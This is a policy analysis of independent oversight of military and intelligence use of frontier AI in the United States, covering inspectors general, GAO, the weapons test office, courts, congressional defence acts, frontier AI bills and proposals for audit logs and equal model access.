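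If companies stopped releasing their best models, the agencies could either lose access to them or gain exclusive access. The executive order sets a period of access before release, which might never start if no release is planned. Officials would then know less than they do now about the strongest AI in the country. Alternatively, they could ask for access to the internal models or demand it under the Defense Production Act. Only the government and a few companies would then have the new models, while the public would have older ones. This could come about for good safety reasons.

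One proposal in Mills' article is to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders the models' benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. This would reduce misuse by hackers, but it would also let a few executives decide how much help each outsider gets. Agencies with large contracts and legal powers would be in a good position to ask for more help.

### Power that doesn't depend on a better model

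Security agencies can gain a lot of power from AI even without the most capable models, because they have data and legal authority that nobody else has. Until now, they have lacked the staff to make full use of either.

Surveillance under Section 702, for example, collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. Suppose the total is 300 million and the average message is 500 tokens long, or a little under 400 words. An analyst who read 500 messages a day for 230 days a year would read 115,000, so reading everything would take about 2,600 analysts. A model would have to process 150 billion tokens, which would cost $1.2 million at Anthropic's public price for Fable 5.2. A 20-token verdict on each message would add $240,000, at $40 per million output tokens.

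An agency would pay a different price on a classified network, and the message length is a guess, but the job would still be affordable if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Models that are a year or two old can easily sort messages by topic. The law might forbid the job or the model might refuse to do it, but a shortage of staff would no longer prevent it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI will remove the need for many people's cooperation. This part of its argument applies most directly to the arrangements of 2026, because replacing 2,600 readers with a model that anyone can buy has that effect. Exclusive access would make the problem worse, but the problem exists without it.

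An AI company with a much better model still lacks a security agency's powers. OpenAI can't intercept foreign communications, arrest anyone or order a strike. An agency can use even last year's model in ways that would be crimes for the company. The danger would be greatest if one organization had both the better model and these powers. That could happen, for example, if the government took control of a company's internal models or if an agency came to rely on a company's staff to run its systems.

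Equal access to models would therefore help Congress less than it might seem. With Fable 5.2, congressional staff could read the Pentagon's public reports much faster and check them for contradictions, but they couldn't use it on intercepted messages, prompt logs or contract sections that the executive hasn't given them.

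## How much independent oversight the arrangements allow

Oversight of AI on classified networks depends mainly on who has a right to see the records and how they can act on what they find. Oversight counts as independent here if the overseer doesn't take direction from the agency using the AI and can either obtain information or impose consequences.

Suppose again that a Pentagon office has a model write profiles of 5,000 people who were near an anti-war protest. The evidence would be the prompts, the purchase records for the location data and the memo in which the office's lawyers approved the work. All of it would be on Pentagon systems, and much of it would probably be classified.

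| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | What it has done since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents, mostly when they ask | Records and testimony by subpoena; laws and budgets | Passed the 2026 defence act; drafted rules on autonomous weapons |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, including logs | Documents, unless the defence secretary blocks the inquiry | Reviewed the CDAO's plans in 2024; lost its head in 2025 |
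| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with an exception for intelligence | Can sue for records; can only recommend changes | Reported on responsible AI, AI purchases and weapons testing |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Test data for programmes on its list | Tests of major weapons before full production | Lost most of its staff; withdrew its public reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Agency records; can only recommend changes | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
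| Courts | What the parties to a case submit | Binding orders | Issued conflicting rulings on Anthropic |
| Freedom-of-information requesters | Unclassified records, often redacted | Can sue for records | Obtained over 400 pages of contract papers |
| Outside evaluators | Public models and some unreleased ones | Nothing | Tested models, but not classified deployments |
| Companies' own staff | From nothing to daily contact with users | Nothing; can report, protest or resign | Signed letters; at least one senior resignation |

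None of the bodies in the table both routinely sees prompts and can order an agency to stop. An inspector general could read all 5,000 profiles but could only report on them. A judge could forbid the work, but only after somebody sued and showed that the government had profiled them. Congress has the most power, since it can demand records and change the law, but it has to know what to ask for. A committee also needs a majority to issue a subpoena, and in 2025 and 2026 the president's party had that majority in both houses.

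### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general work inside agencies but choose their own investigations. The Pentagon's inspector general is the overseer most likely to obtain the prompts, because the law gives the office access to the department's records, including classified ones. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress.

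On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening, including the Pentagon's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again after 30 days.

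The inspector general offices kept their staff and powers, so it's hard to measure how much the dismissals weakened them. A new inspector general can open the same investigations, but knows that the last one was dismissed. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) last examined AI policy in a report of 14 November 2024 on the CDAO's plan for adopting AI. That was seven months before the first of the frontier AI contracts, and the office doesn't appear to have published a review of those contracts.

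The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has the narrower job of reviewing counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one. Two of the three sued, and their case was still before the courts when James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too. The board doesn't appear to have regained its quorum.

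Even a full board might have missed the protest profiles, because its power to investigate depended on the office's stated purpose. It could have investigated a search for terrorists, but probably not an effort to protect a base from vandals. The lack of a full board matters more for Section 702 surveillance, which the board has reviewed in detail and where a model could soon read far more than analysts do.

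### The test office after May 2025

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Twenty of the original posts were vacant. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and replaced its acting director (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, 64% below the original figure. The list of programmes under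 the office's oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had not been below 237 since at least 2021. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or completed testing, so the staff cuts explain only part of the drop.

In his memo, Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He acknowledged the trade-off that November, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The argument has some merit, since soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are also at risk. GAO identified no faulty system that had reached troops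 because of the cuts, but it finished its audit about a year after they began, and an inadequately tested weapon may not fail until troops use it in combat.

The cuts affected the office's ability to oversee AI. Defense News reported that Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies, although a new cyber unit recovered faster than most other units. Staff lost access to test data for about two months and now have less secure workspace, which makes it harder to oversee classified work. The office also covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use that route to avoid operational testing.

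The four AI companies' agreements are probably outside the office's main duties, because they are for prototypes and are far smaller than a major weapons programme. The office would be more likely to examine a large system that contains an AI model, such as a drone or a targeting network, but it has little capacity for that, with 45 posts for 173 programmes.

The public also has less access to the office's findings. By 31 July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation. In a letter to Hegseth, they asked 26 numbered questions and set a deadline of 26 August. Both belonged to the minority party on their committees, so they could not issue a subpoena to compel answers.

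### What GAO found at the Pentagon

GAO has published more about military AI than any other independent body in the table. It employs auditors with security clearances and can sue an agency that withholds records, unless the records concern an activity the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It therefore has a decent chance of finding out how the Army uses a model for logistics, but a much smaller chance of finding out how the NSA uses one.

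*Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO report of 14 October 2026, examines who checks that the Pentagon's uses of AI are safe and lawful. Officials put the number of uses at 378 as of February. The Pentagon calls the work of checking them "Responsible AI", and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for this work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

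The council meant to coordinate Responsible AI across the armed services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon awarded all four frontier AI contracts during those months. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

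GAO also asked ten Pentagon components about one AI use each. Four said theirs had no requirements matching the department's Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to estimate how common this is among the other 368, and some may be harmless office tools. "Don't know" is a more worrying answer about monitoring than "no", because it suggests that nobody had been given the job.

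Two other changes put Responsible AI closer to the people promoting adoption. In August 2025 the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy defence secretary, began reporting to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with the AI companies. Then Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave the Responsible AI office, whose job was to restrain some uses of AI, the additional task of avoiding suppliers' usage restrictions.

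The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations, to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage, but GAO can't make it carry them out. An earlier GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon finish working out who belongs to its AI workforce, was still open in August 2026. In October GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier advice.

### Courts, requesters and evaluators

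Courts have produced the strongest results since 2024, but nearly always for a company. Anthropic could show exactly how the government had harmed it and could afford good lawyers, and its case put the emails, memos and technical details of a classified deployment on the public record. A protester with a profile in a Pentagon database would have none of those advantages. Both rulings concerned how the government treated a supplier, and neither court decided whether the Pentagon had used Claude lawfully.

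People can file freedom-of-information requests without proving that anyone harmed them. The Intercept obtained redacted contract documents through such a request, but Protect Democracy got nothing on the framework for reviewing models before release. The law exempts properly classified information, companies' trade secrets and officials' internal deliberations. Requests therefore work best for contracts and policies, and are unlikely to produce the prompts from a classified network.

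Outside evaluators know more about the models than about how they are used. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested unreleased models, but CAISI is part of the executive branch and has reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments. In 2025 the Pentagon's CDAO wouldn't say whether it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defence official wrote only that the department would assess the models' risks as part of the prototype work.

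Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the Pentagon could have described its approach to testing without revealing anything sensitive. He also wanted to know whether the companies had supplied their model weights, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights. This probably means it doesn't give customers a copy to inspect, since its models do run in classified clouds that others control.

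Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that military and safety-critical systems have always required independent assessment of their makers' claims. Because the Pentagon is the buyer, its own tests of frontier models are independent only of the companies that sell them.

### Employees who object

Staff at these companies have changed their employer's military policy once. After employees protested in 2018, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse and published a pledge not to build weapons. The employees succeeded because there were many of them, Google needed them, and the work was a small part of its business.

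Protests in 2026 achieved less. In February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the limits Anthropic was defending. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement. Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the contract. It had already added its clause on purchased data, so public criticism, including from its own staff, may have had some effect on the wording. Google signed its classified agreement two months later.

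Staff protests mostly concern what a company has agreed to, because few employees have the clearances to find out what happens afterwards. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report wrongdoing on a contract to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The law refers to contractors and grantees, so it may not clearly cover people working under "other transaction" agreements, the kind the four companies signed in 2025.

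The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security flaws or lawbreaking at AI companies. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. The bill would require fewer resources than most other reforms under discussion, and it would help overseers who have the power to act but don't know where to look.

### Why the civilian rules don't apply

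In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set rules for civilian agencies' use of risky, or "high-impact", AI. Agencies must test it before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep humans in charge and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these steps, but the agency must report the waivers. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI.

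OMB's memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, which are used for intelligence, military and classified work. By law, these don't include systems for routine business such as payroll, logistics and personnel. The Pentagon also doesn't have to list its individual AI uses in the public inventory.

The civilian rules arguably apply when a clerk on GenAI.mil uses a model to help decide which employees to promote, but they don't apply when an analyst uses the same model on a classified network to help choose a target.

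Some of these exemptions have good reasons. A public list of intelligence tools would help foreign spies, and the military can't offer people an appeal before it bombs them. But agencies can test and monitor systems in secret, so neither reason explains an exemption from testing or monitoring. The Biden administration had parallel rules for national security systems, but outsiders can't tell whether the policy that Trump ordered in June 2026 has similar requirements.

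### What Congress has enacted

Congress writes most of its rules for the military into a yearly defence authorisation act. Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, after it passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The 2026 act has nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026).

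Many of these measures promote or secure military AI, but a few help overseers. One requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. Another requires it to tell the defence committees when it waives the review of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The notice arrives after the decision, but without it the committees might never hear of a waiver.

Section 904 of the act also tells the defence secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. The following year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In a separate spending law, Congress gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. Committees can punish a late report by withholding money or blocking nominations, but they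 rarely do.

### Autonomous weapons, surveillance and the 2027 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June 2026. For autonomous weapons and military AI, it would turn the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, spell out some of what it means. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

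- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down;
- have a fail-safe that returns control to a person;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also set up a repository for recording failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit using them to choose targets.

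The draft's record-keeping requirement would help overseers most. An inspector reviewing a bad strike would find a record of what the system recommended and why far more useful than a standard of "appropriate judgment." The draft also requires the test office to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, and the office would need far more than 45 posts to do so.

In the bill, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the AI text came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it into the draft, so it has a better chance of becoming law than most proposals on the subject. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still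 had to agree on a common text, and provisions that only one chamber supports often disappear at that stage. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include "robust guardrails".

The draft does less about surveillance, and it is less specific about protecting Americans at home than the competing Democratic bills, by senators including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. The most direct fix for purchased data is an older bill unrelated to AI, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Even if it had become law, it might not have covered a base security office that was neither a police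 nor an intelligence agency.

### Three bills on frontier AI

By early December 2026, members of Congress had also made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI developers, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature | Likely effect on military use |
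|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the evaluations include government versions |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Depends on whether delivery to one classified customer counts as release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators might see government versions before delivery |

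The last column is inferred from the bills' main features. None of the three appears to set rules for how the armed forces use a model. All three would also put the new regulator inside the executive branch, where the president can usually replace its leaders. That may be fine for checking a company, but it is a weak check on the Pentagon. The power to block releases would give the executive more control over who gets the best models.

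Two other bills De Mooy describes would give people outside the executive branch more information. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

### Would reports, logs and equal access work?

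Officials commonly object that more oversight of military AI slows operations and exposes secrets. Both objections deserve a serious answer, because an analyst can't wait for a committee hearing during a battle, and a leak about how the US chooses targets could get people killed.

Regular reports to cleared committees would be a good first step. Secrecy is a weak objection, because the intelligence committees already receive information about covert action and other very sensitive programmes. Members do sometimes leak, but so do officials. Reports written after an operation don't delay it. They do take staff time, and the Pentagon has a fair complaint about that. The number of reports it owes Congress rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, and working out who should write one could take three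 to six months.

That complaint is less convincing now that the Pentagon drafts some of these reports with AI. The main weakness of reports is that the agency under scrutiny writes them. A short list of numbers would be harder to distort than a long narrative. It would show how many people used each model, how many waivers officials granted, how many incidents they recorded, and how often a supplier's filter blocked a request.

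De Mooy proposes something similar for the government's review of unreleased models. The public would get yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and a log of any waivers. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the programme would need fresh approval from Congress to continue. The risk of losing the programme matters because a deadline with no penalty is easy to miss, as the test office's overdue report shows. Few officials would let a whole programme lapse to avoid publishing yearly statistics.

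Logs that inspectors can audit would reveal more than reports, because the agency doesn't choose what goes into them. Many systems already record prompts, which takes almost no time. The secrecy objection is stronger for logs than for reports, because a complete log of what analysts ask would be one of the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal. But the agency runs that risk as soon as it keeps the log for its own purposes. Inspectors could read it on the classified network, under the same access rules, without making a copy. The agency would also need to store it so that nobody could alter or delete entries unnoticed.

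Inspectors could detect mass surveillance without reading every prompt. Suppose a network handles a million prompts a day, and on one day 5,000 of them ask for profiles of protesters. If an inspector reads 1,000 of that day's prompts at random, the chance of missing all the profile requests is about 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or 0.7%. Reading the sample would take roughly two days. If users had profiled only 20 people, with one prompt each, a sample of the same size would include at least one of those requests about 2% of the time.

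Random audits are therefore likely to find large-scale abuse but likely to miss a vendetta against a few people, which would have to be caught through complaints, whistleblowers and automatic risk scores like the ones Claude Gov records. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises the abuse, which is harder if someone has split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The inspector needs job protection too, or the audit could stop as soon as the inspector finds something embarrassing.

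The third proposal is to give Congress, the courts and auditors AI as good as the executive branch's. It wouldn't slow any operation, though it does create some risk, since each additional user of a model like Mythos might misuse it or lose a password. But Anthropic gave private companies access to Mythos in spring 2026, and it's hard to see why GAO's cleared auditors would be more dangerous than those companies' staff.

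Better models would help GAO and the inspectors general more than they would help an ordinary congressional office, because auditors have access to records worth searching. With a frontier model on the classified network, a small team could screen all million prompts instead of sampling 1,000, which would make the vendetta against 20 people much easier to find. The auditors should probably use a different company's model from the one they are auditing, because two models from the same company might overlook the same things. They would also have to buy it themselves, because an overseer that borrowed its tools from the executive could lose them as suddenly as civilian agencies lost Claude in February 2026.
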